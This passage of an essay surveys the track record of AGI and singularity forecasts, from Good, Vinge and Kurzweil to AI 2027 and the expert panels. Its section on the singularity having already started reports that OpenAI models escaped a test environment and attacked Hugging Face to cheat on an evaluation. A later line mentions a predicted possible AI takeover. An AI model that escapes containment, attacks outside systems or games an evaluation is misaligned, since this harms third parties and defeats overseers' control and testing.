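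Good was more careful, saying only that an ultraintelligent machine was more likely than not to be built within the twentieth century. A forecaster who is 51% sure should expect to be wrong almost half the time, so Good's one miss is weak evidence against his judgement.

Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. It did not arrive before 2005, and the window is still open. He also predicted that the "means" to create such an intelligence would exist within thirty years, by 2023. That prediction is harder to judge, because by most estimates of the brain's computing power the hardware existed by then, but nobody knew what program to run on it. The NESS's *Is the AI Singularity Coming?* (2024) reports that Ben Goertzel, the computer scientist who popularised the term AGI, expected a singularity within three to eight years,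 or between 2027 and 2032.

The failed predictions tend to give dates that are too early, as do HP's forecast for memristors, Markram's for a simulated brain and von Foerster's for population growth. But people remember bold forecasts best, so famous failures are a poor sample. In the early 1970s Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, surveyed 63 of his colleagues. Their median estimate was that human-level AI was fifty years away, which would have been about 2022. According to AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions*, most modern surveys give a shorter wait, commonly twenty to forty years. Michie's survey apparently offered no choice between twenty and fifty years, so its median is rough, but Simon and Minsky still don't seem to have been typical of their field.

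### Ninety-five forecasts

The best-known attempt to collect a fairer sample is *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012). It draws on a literature search by two researchers at the Singularity Institute (later MIRI), who found 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI or something close to it.

Armstrong reduced each of the 95 predictions to a single year. If a forecaster gave a range, Armstrong took the midpoint, and if a forecaster gave a year with a 50% chance, he took that year. If a forecaster dated only a weaker or stronger form of AI, he used that date unadjusted. Some of these choices matter a lot. AI Impacts later pointed out that someone who expects AI "in about 100 years" and someone who expects it "within about 100 years" probably mean much the same thing, but the midpoint rule could put their dates fifty years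 apart.

Before looking at the data, Armstrong and Sotala expected the forecasts to be poor. Experts judge well when they face similar problems repeatedly and quickly find out whether they were right. Someone who forecasts the arrival of the first human-level AI gets one attempt and often dies before learning the result.

The data seemed to confirm this. Two experts' predicted dates were often fifty years apart. Predictions most often put the date 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 21 of 62 by experts (34%) and 13 of 33 by non-experts (39%). The fifteen predictions that had already failed had a similar spread. One popular explanation for the preference is that a date about twenty years away makes a researcher's work look important but is too distant to embarrass them during their career.

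The comparison between experts and laypeople rested on a mistake. Katja Grace, who runs AI Impacts, noticed that the published spreadsheet had no column for whether the forecaster was an expert. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, concluded that Armstrong and Sotala had misread a column about how people reached their predictions. The label "expert authority" in that column covered both experts who gave no further reasons and laypeople who relied on experts, so the comparison counted experts who offered a model or an argument as non-experts. Kurzweil, Moravec and Good each appeared on both sides, depending on whether they gave reasons for a particular prediction. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the error.

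Armstrong then divided the forecasters by what they actually did. The table combines his percentages with medians from AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a cleaned version of the data with 65 predictions:

| Group | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years | Median year, predictions since 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 |
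| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 2030 |
| Others | 13% | 50% | 2101 |
| All | 36% | 22% | 2042 |

Some of these groups contain only six people, so the exact figures mean little. But AGI researchers clearly expected AI sooner than other AI researchers. They may have known more about the subject, or people who expected AGI soon may have been more likely to enter the field. The table doesn't show which. People who volunteer predictions also tend to have exciting ones, and similar people who answered surveys gave dates about ten years later.

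AI Impacts found a second problem, in the comparison with failed predictions. Suppose equal numbers of people in 1980, 1990 and 2000 predicted AI in 10, 20 and 30 years. By the end of 2010, all three sets of 10-year predictions have failed, but only two sets of 20-year predictions and one set of 30-year predictions. Half of the failures are 10-year predictions, although these were only a third of all predictions. Failed predictions should therefore have shorter spans on average than predictions in general. If they don't, later forecasters must have chosen different spans from earlier ones, which undermines the inference that today's forecasts will fail in the same way.

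Forecasts made before and after 2000 put AI a similar number of years away, except for six from before 1980, which all put it closer than the overall median of 30 years. So the predicted date has mostly moved later as time has passed. This suggests that forecasters weren't learning much from what happened in between, but a sensible forecaster's predicted date could also move this way. If AGI has a 3.4% chance of arriving in any given year, there is a 50% chance that it arrives within 20 years. If a year goes by without it, the 50% date is again 20 years away.

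### Do people predict AI just in time to save themselves?

Some people suspect that forecasters predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, but in time to save them. Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired*, named this the Maes-Garreau law in 2007. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of those (22%) fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

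If the law were true, older people would also predict AI sooner than younger people. In the cleaned data, the correlation between age and the predicted wait was practically zero (−0.017). These data don't support the law, though hope may still influence forecasts in other ways.

### How Kurzweil earned both 86% and 7%

Kurzweil is unusual in having published hundreds of predictions with dates attached. *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which he wrote in the 1990s, describes the world as he expected it to be in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. People have marked his predictions several times, with wildly different results:

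| Who marked them | Which predictions | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 147 for 2009 | 86% | 2% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172 for 2009 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | The same 172 | 30% | 57% |
| 34 volunteers in 2020 | 105 for 2019 | 24% | 67% |
| Luu | 59 from several books | 7% | 93% |

The first row comes from *How My Predictions Are Faring* (Kurzweil, 2010), in which Kurzweil rated 115 of his predictions entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. For *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong (2013) asked volunteers to rate each statement on a five-point scale from "true" to "false", and people on the volunteering site Youtopia separately did the same. The figures for 2019 are from Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?*, and the lowest mark is from *Futurist predictions* by the programmer Dan Luu (2022). In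 the volunteers' rows, "right" includes "weakly true" and "wrong" includes "weakly false".

Much of the disagreement comes from people reading the predictions differently. Kurzweil wrote that most portable computers in 2009 would have no keyboards. He marked this as true because he counted music players, cameras and phones as portable computers, while many readers would think of laptops. He also predicted displays that project images directly onto the eye. He considered a few military and specialist devices enough to make this true, since he hadn't claimed that such displays would be common. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* also found his predictions hard to score.

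Kurzweil was also flexible about dates. In June 2009 nobody could buy a telephone that translated speech, but by December there were popular apps that did. He argues that he made predictions for decades, not single years, so being a year or two late should count as essentially correct. That standard is reasonable for judging his general picture of the future, but it might be too loose for planning products, which is why he says he began making forecasts.

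The marks also depend on how people divide the text into predictions. In one passage, Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. A volunteer marked the first half false and the second half true, so Kurzweil got one success out of two, even though the passage's only surprising claim was wrong. A forecaster can raise a score by adding safe predictions, or by predicting one trend in many forms. Someone who correctly expects faster chips could make separate predictions about laptops, phones and supercomputers and count three successes.

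Luu read the predictions strictly and marked a different set, taken from a Wikipedia list that a business partner of Kurzweil's had cited as evidence for the 86%. Luu also objects to how people use the volunteers' marks for 2019. About 12% of all the marks were "true", but when he averages the marks for each prediction, only 3 of the 105 predictions come out as true. Averaging also reduces the share that are clearly false, from 52% of the individual marks to 32 predictions (30%). This is because it moves disputed predictions into the middle of the scale, which makes Kurzweil look both right and wrong less often.

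The volunteers had no stake in Kurzweil's reputation, so their accuracy figure of 30% to 42% for his 2009 predictions is more believable than his own. Armstrong considered this acceptable for ten-year forecasts and thought Kurzweil was much worse at judging his own predictions than at making them. The predictions for 2019, made twenty years ahead, were less accurate. The volunteers unanimously judged five of them false, all about virtual reality or lifelike remote presence. The prediction they rated most accurate was that the human underclass would still be an issue.

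Some readers think Kurzweil was mostly early, and that his picture of 2009 fitted 2019 quite well. His 1999 forecast of human-level AI by 2029 would move to 2039 if he is always about ten years early, or to 2059 if things take twice as long as he expects. But it is doubtful that one correction fits all his predictions. One commenter noticed that his software predictions, such as speech recognition and machine translation, had done much better than those about biology and new kinds of hardware, such as carbon nanotube chips, which were nowhere near replacing silicon. If this pattern holds, his date for human-level AI deserves more trust than his 2045 date for the singularity, because merging brains with computers depends heavily on biology and new hardware.

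Kurzweil's forecasts about life expectancy show how predicted dates can slip. Luu points out that in 2001 Kurzweil expected medicine to be adding more than a year to people's remaining life expectancy every year by 2011. By 2016, 15 years after that forecast, he had postponed the date by 18 years, to 2029.

### Were older futurists any better?

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, wanted to know how well thoughtful people predict technology several decades ahead. He chose the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, who were famous for their stories rather than for accurate predictions. Arb Research, a small company, went through about a third of their non-fiction and scored the predictions, most of which were made at least 30 years ahead.

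Karnofsky (2022), in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, reported that about half of Asimov's predictions were right, including some that were far from obvious. Clarke did about as well, though his correct predictions were less impressive, and Heinlein got about 35% right. Karnofsky accepts that nobody knows what score would count as good, because that depends on how hard the predictions were. He argued that these writers were mostly guessing, so people who study AI carefully should do better, and that even a 50% record would be good enough to take their forecasts seriously.

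Luu replied that Karnofsky had left near misses out of the calculation and should have counted them as misses. Some of the predictions graded "correct" also said only that something "may well" happen, or that an existing trend would continue. Readers also found predictions that had been graded too harshly. In 1949 Heinlein wrote that space travel would come much sooner than in fifty years, and the first person orbited the Earth in 1961. One commenter on Karnofsky's essay complained that Arb had marked this prediction as incorrect.

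Even if the scores are right, a 50% record on ordinary technology doesn't mean that a forecast of superintelligence has a 50% chance of being right. Most of Asimov's correct predictions were about technology engineers could develop step by step.

Forecasters can also get a high hit rate by being cautious. Luu gave 100% to the economist Bryan Caplan, who mostly bet against other people's extreme claims. Luu found that the bolder forecasters who did well knew their field in depth and learned from their mistakes, whereas the professional futurists tended to apply one big idea to everything. *Futurism's Track Record* gives the more favourable impression that futurists are good at judging what will become possible but often expect it too soon.

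### When forecasters were too slow

By contrast, forecasts of AI performance on benchmarks in the early 2020s were too low. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts for MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. The forecasters expected the best model to solve about 13% of the problems by June 2022, but the best model solved 50%.

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger tournament in 2022. Its participants included AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier forecasting competitions. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the AI experts gave 8.6%. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. In 2026 the institute said that recent results suggested its median expert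 was still substantially underestimating progress.

People with good general forecasting records did worse here than the specialists. They tend to assume, reasonably, that dramatic change is rare, but it was not rare in this case.

Other forecasters have since expected too much. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that forecasters, as a group, expected more progress in 2025 than occurred, though Epoch AI doesn't think they should change their views much as a result. Forecasters who learn that they have underestimated progress may overcorrect. Neither sceptics nor enthusiasts can therefore assume that AI forecasts always err in the same direction.

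### AI 2027 marks its own work

The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, made many specific predictions about the next few months, so it was much easier to check than Simon's or Vinge's forecasts. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project's review of its own scenario, found that AI had progressed at about 65% of the predicted pace on the measurable predictions. If that pace continued, an event that the scenario places 24 months after publication would come after about 37 months.

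A forecast can be nearly right about how well AI will perform by a given date and still misjudge how fast it improves. The scenario expected coding agents to score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of real software problems, by the middle of 2025. *Checking in on AI-2027* notes that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 scored 80% in August and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 82% at the end of September, which it considers remarkably close. But if the best agents had started at 70%, for example, reaching 80% on time would miss the target by only five points and still be two-thirds of the predicted gain.

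The benchmark was also flawed. In February 2026 OpenAI reported that it had audited 138 of the problems that models often failed and found that at least 59% had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. If a model fell a few points short, its score might have understated its ability.

The overall figure also combines very different results. Company revenue ran ahead of the scenario. The lowest mark was for how much AI speeds up AI research. After the scenario came out, METR published an experiment in which experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools than without them, and the authors lowered their estimate of how much AI had been helping at the start. One of them explained in a reply on the blog Second Thoughts that this revision accounted for most of the low mark, and that the speed-up had grown at a more respectable rate. The AI Futures Project therefore suspects that the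 published grade may be too harsh. Like Kurzweil, the authors graded themselves, but they gave themselves a poor mark. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since* also stresses that they can't confidently predict a particular year.

*Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, predicted AGI by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) reviewed eight of the essay's main predictions in mid-2026 and rated three as on track, two as open, two as too early to judge and one as a clear failure. The failed prediction was that open models, which anyone can download, would fade.

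Anthropic's forecast of "powerful AI" by early 2027 is also nearly due. In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Redwood Research gave the forecast about a 6% chance of coming true and regretted that Anthropic hadn't made intermediate predictions. Without them, nobody could tell whether the forecast was on course until its date had almost arrived.

### From milestones to a singularity

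Someone who forecasts benchmark scores well understands how fast AI is improving at those tests. Using the scores to predict when AGI will arrive also requires an assumption about how they relate to AGI. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and the AI company Mechanize, who disagree about when AGI will arrive largely because they disagree about how well benchmarks measure progress towards it. Both could predict next year's scores perfectly and still give dates for AGI that are decades apart.

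Predictability also depends on the kind of progress. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish work that needs only effort and money from work that needs a new idea. Project managers can often estimate how long the first kind will take, and Moore's law held for decades because thousands of engineers kept making similar improvements. But mathematicians rarely try to predict when someone will prove the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859. A good record of predicting language-model benchmarks is therefore relevant to forecasts that AGI will come from training larger models for longer. It is nearly useless for predicting when someone will discover a cortical learning algorithm, because researchers don't know how many new ideas they still need.

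Distant events are harder to predict. In studies by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, which Luu summarises, experts' political and economic forecasts were little better than chance five years ahead. Luu thinks technology can be easier to forecast, because a forecaster may only have to judge whether an established trend will continue. That method is little help for predicting what happens after a singularity, when by definition earlier trends are no longer a guide.

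We can't tell whether human-level AI is possible by counting failed forecasts. If it arrives in 2040, every forecast of an earlier year will have been wrong, and at the end of 2039 the record will look the same as if it were impossible. Asking why a forecast failed is more useful. In the late 1970s Moravec expected supercomputers to reach a trillion operations per second by the late 1990s, and human-level AI to come with them. Supercomputers reached that speed, but human-level AI didn't arrive. Either he had set the hardware requirement too low, or the right software was missing, or both. Byrnes doesn't base his forecast of brain-like AI in 5 to 25 years on any trend or model, so people will learn much less from it if it fails.

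## What futurists and researchers expect now

Byrnes is unusual in forecasting brain-like AI. Most people who give dates today forecast AGI, superintelligence or AI that can do AI research, and several call one of these a singularity. The table describes each event as the forecaster does, and "singularity" in this section means whatever the speaker means by it.

| Who | Event | Date or probability | Expected character | Statement made |
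|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ray Kurzweil | People merge with AI and multiply their intelligence millions of times | About 2045 | Merger with humans | 2024 |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | A "takeoff" towards superintelligence | Already under way | Gradual | June 2025, July 2026 |
| Elon Musk, xAI | "The Singularity", not defined | Already under way | Not stated | July 2026 |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | The singularity, not defined | In its "foothills" | Not stated | May 2026 |
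| Jack Clark, Anthropic | AI that could build its own successor without help | 60% by the end of 2028 | Not stated | May 2026 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland | AI that replaces human AI researchers | Likely in 2027 | Sudden | November 2026 |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35% to 65% before 2028 | Sudden | November 2026 |
| Ben Goertzel | Superintelligent AGI | 2027 to 2032, likely by 2030 | Sudden | Early 2024 |
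| Robin Hanson | An economy that doubles within weeks or months | Perhaps within a century | A jump in growth, with no dominant machine | 2000 and 2016 |
| Gary Marcus | The events of *AI 2027* | No date; calls the scenario fiction | None soon | Reported January 2026 |
| Yann LeCun | Human-level AI | No date | None from language models | September 2026 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 | Not part of the question | April–May 2026 |
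| The same institute, superforecasters | The same | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2047 | Not part of the question | April–May 2026 |
| AI Impacts survey | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% by 2042 | Not part of the question | December 2024 |
| AI Impacts survey | Every occupation can be automated | 50% by 2098 | Not part of the question | December 2024 |
| Metaculus | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 | Not part of the question | July 2026 |
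| Metaculus | First general AI system | October 2032 | Not part of the question | July 2026 |

The statements by Kurzweil, Goertzel and Hanson are older than the others, and all three may have changed their minds since.

### A singularity that has already started

In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman (2025) wrote, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." He added that the results so far were much less weird than one might expect. Faster, Please!'s *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public* explains that he relies on several feedback loops at once. AI speeds up research, research produces better AI and robots, and the better AI and robots build the infrastructure for still more powerful AI. The event horizon metaphor doesn't suit his forecast, since he also gives a timeline for what lies beyond it.

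Musk posted "We are in the Singularity" in July 2026, soon after OpenAI models escaped from a test environment. The models had attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, to try to cheat on an evaluation. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes an industry analyst, Brian Jackson, who disagreed. He thought a singularity would also require AI that set its own goals and could sustain itself, whereas these models were pursuing a task people had given them, and OpenAI could still shut them down.

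A system could at least fail Jackson's test. It's hard to say what would count against the claim that the change is gradual and has already begun, because, as Quiroz-Gutierrez points out, people can treat every new ability as further confirmation.

Kurzweil predicts the singularity for 2045, but the jacket of his 2024 book puts superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people, in the 2030s. For anyone who uses "singularity" to mean superintelligence, the 2030s is the date to compare with other forecasts. Kurzweil uses the word as a metaphor for people's inability to comprehend such a change with their present intelligence. He expects them to enhance their minds quickly enough to adapt, so the limit of what they can comprehend would move further into the future as they approached it.

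### Forecasts of automated AI research

Clark makes a much more specific forecast. Cunningham and colleagues report that he expects, with 60% confidence, that some AI will be able to "autonomously build its own successor" before 2029. The forecast is only about ability, so a company might have such a system and still keep people in charge of the work. Clark also didn't say how much better the successor would be, or how soon it would build another. In a 2025 study by METR, experts and superforecasters gave only an 8% to 20% chance that the growth of effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more computation, would triple in speed by 2029. The two forecasts are compatible if AI can build successors without speeding up progress that much.

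Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Lifland are two of the authors of *AI 2027*. They and their colleagues at the AI Futures Project use three milestones:

- An Automated Coder is good enough that an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software.
- A Superhuman AI Researcher is good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.
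- A Top-Expert-Dominating AI matches or beats the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

Their dates have moved in both directions. When the scenario came out in April 2025, Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had just moved from 2027 to 2028, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. That December, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the earlier model had, largely because the forecasters now expected less help from AI before that point. A month later Malcolm Murray, an expert on AI risk, said that many people had pushed their dates back as they saw how uneven AI's performance was. HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026) reports his remark and the new date that Kokotajlo's team gave for superintelligence, 2034.

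The forecasts then moved earlier again. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. A small change followed in August and a large one in November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed AI down. Previously, Lifland's median for this had been about 2030, and Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance of it happening before 2029.

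Their biggest reason was METR's report on Anthropic. They calculate that, if METR is right, AI is speeding up research as much as *AI 2027* predicted for a date five months later. Kokotajlo had thought the chance of such an acceleration was only about 4%. But the calculation depends heavily on an uncertain estimate for one company. They published in a hurry because they considered the news urgent, and warned that the modelling might contain errors, though probably none that would overturn the conclusion.

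Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also reports that Paul Christiano now predicts very rapid progress very soon, with a possible AI takeover within 6 to 12 months, and wants a pause. This is a striking change for the main advocate of a gradual takeoff, who had expected to see years of rapid economic growth first. A takeover within a year would probably come before that growth.

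METR's report may fall well short of supporting the new forecasts. Tadepalli at first endorsed its findings in an explainer, but *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that they concern only the automation of AI research. Most people who expect superintelligence late, he says, doubt the next step, because they think an AI that excels at AI research would still have to collect data in other fields before it could surpass experts in them. He adds that extra computing power for experiments may explain a good deal of Anthropic's progress. METR had ruled out faster growth in the computation used for training, which is separate from the computation used for experiments.

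Records of how companies use AI also suggest slower progress. In November, Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* used data from OpenAI and Google to argue that AI completes much shorter tasks in real work than on benchmarks. Between June and October, the length of real task that OpenAI's systems completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly than *AI 2027* or METR's trend would predict. Naam had little comparable data from Anthropic, so he and METR could both be right about the companies they studied.

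Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who expects models to improve at AI research as they have at mathematics. In 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and by his account one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 2026 after 88 hours. There are seven of these famous problems, each with a million-dollar prize, and six were still open in 2025. Patel thinks a capable system can likewise make progress in AI research by persistently working through many overlooked ideas. The comparison is weakest where testing an idea requires training a large model, which takes far longer than checking a proof.

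### What the panels expect

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public. Under its demanding definition, AGI is a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The institute asked when most of its panel would agree that such a system exists, which could be some time after one first appears.

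In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gives an 80% chance that this happens before 2100. Assuming that it does, the experts' medians are a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Without that assumption, the chances fall to about 20%, 40% and 60%, and the chance reaches 50% in the late 2050s. These adjusted figures are approximate because the institute took the median of each answer separately.

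One of the institute's questions came close to asking about a singularity, though none did so directly. It used a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver that puts electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans, which Vinge compared to the singularity, at level 10. On average, experts gave AI an 11% chance of reaching level 10 by 2040, and superforecasters gave it 8.5%. Both groups thought level 8 most likely.

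These views shifted slightly between mid-2025 and spring 2026. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The panel may be too slow to adjust. It expected that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete software tasks about three and a half hours long 80% of the time, but METR announced a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey had closed.

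Results in mathematics suggest the same. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or help substantially, by 2040. If the solution Patel mentions holds up, this happened in about a year. Murphy and colleagues also found that most of the panel's forecasts implied much slower progress than AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence.

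AI Impacts surveys people who publish at leading AI conferences and in one journal. In 2016, respondents gave 2061 as the year by which there was a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The date was 2059 in the 2022 survey, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the latest round, answered in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) notes that the expected wait fell from 45 years to 18 in eight years.

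Only 10% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted for that round replied, and it analysed 1,580 responses. Researchers at the leading companies are probably underrepresented, since those companies now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts draws on. The results weren't published until September 2026, and they don't measure how researchers reacted to the progress of 2025 and 2026.

Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts, requires the first general AI system to pass a long Turing test and assemble a complicated model car, among other things. The "weakly general" system needs no physical skills, which helps explain why forecasters expect it four years earlier. In 2020 they thought the stronger system was about 50 years away. By the end of 2024 their median forecast was 2031, and by July 2026 it had moved slightly later, to October 2032.

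### Why the dates can't simply be compared

The AI Impacts survey shows how much a forecast can depend on the question. Its respondents gave 2042 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2098 for the automation of every occupation. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the second event should follow the first almost at once. Different expectations about technology therefore can't explain the 56-year gap, and the researchers who ran the survey don't know why it is so large. People may think of different obstacles when they picture a whole job. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports an even wider gap in the previous round, with 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations.

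By comparison, only 23 years separate Kokotajlo and Lifland's 2027 from the experts' 2050, and those dates also refer to different events, but the two groups do disagree. Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues give a 35% to 65% chance that AI can automate all white-collar work before 2028. The median expert's answers imply only about a 20% chance by 2039 of a system that has to beat the 90th percentile, not the very best. The panel's conditions about cost, commercial release and general agreement would add some delay, but probably not enough to explain the gap.

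Many of the forecasts are also conditional. The AI Impacts question assumes that science continues without disruption, and the 2027 forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. Lifland and his colleagues are campaigning for such a slowdown, and if they succeed, the lack of a Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2027 would not show that their forecast was wrong.

Journalists have also confused the most likely year for an event with the median year. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 20% chance of happening in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in each of the next two years and less in every later year. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2030, when the total first passes 50%. The title of *AI 2027* came from a most likely year. Longterm Wiki's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* notes that the Guardian, the Washington Post and the Independent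 compared such years with later medians, which made the forecasters seem to have changed their minds more than they had.

Altman says OpenAI has an internal goal of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but that the company might fail completely to reach it.

Several of the forecasters have a financial interest in what people believe. Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Clark help to run companies that sell AI, and investors pay more for a company that seems close to a major breakthrough. Goertzel was partly promoting his own software, OpenCog Hyperon, when he made his forecast. LeCun co-founded a company that is pursuing an alternative to language models, so his doubts about them suit his business too. Kokotajlo and Lifland have no such product, but they want governments to act, and an early date makes action seem more urgent. These interests don't show that any forecast is wrong, but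 they are a reason to give more weight to published evidence than to a speaker's position.

### How many of these dates depend on brain-like AI?

None of the 11 people in the table bases a date on progress towards AI that learns as the brain does. Hanson comes closest, since his scenario requires copied brains, but he drew his rough timing from the history of economic growth. Kurzweil compares computers' processing power with the brain's, which computers could match without working like a brain. According to The NESS, Goertzel extrapolated from recent AI progress and from Kurzweil's law, and hoped to reach AGI by connecting many specialised programs. Clark, Kokotajlo and Lifland expect the systems companies are already building to take over more and more of AI research.

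LeCun and Marcus agree with Byrnes that language models lack something essential. LeCun wants machines to learn a model of the world from video and other sensory data, somewhat as animals do, but he has not predicted that this would lead to a singularity. The panels were asked what AI will be able to do, not how it will work, so their medians combine forecasts from people who expect today's methods to be enough and people who think a new one is needed. None of the questions mentioned brain-like AI, which Byrnes forecasts in 5 to 25 years.
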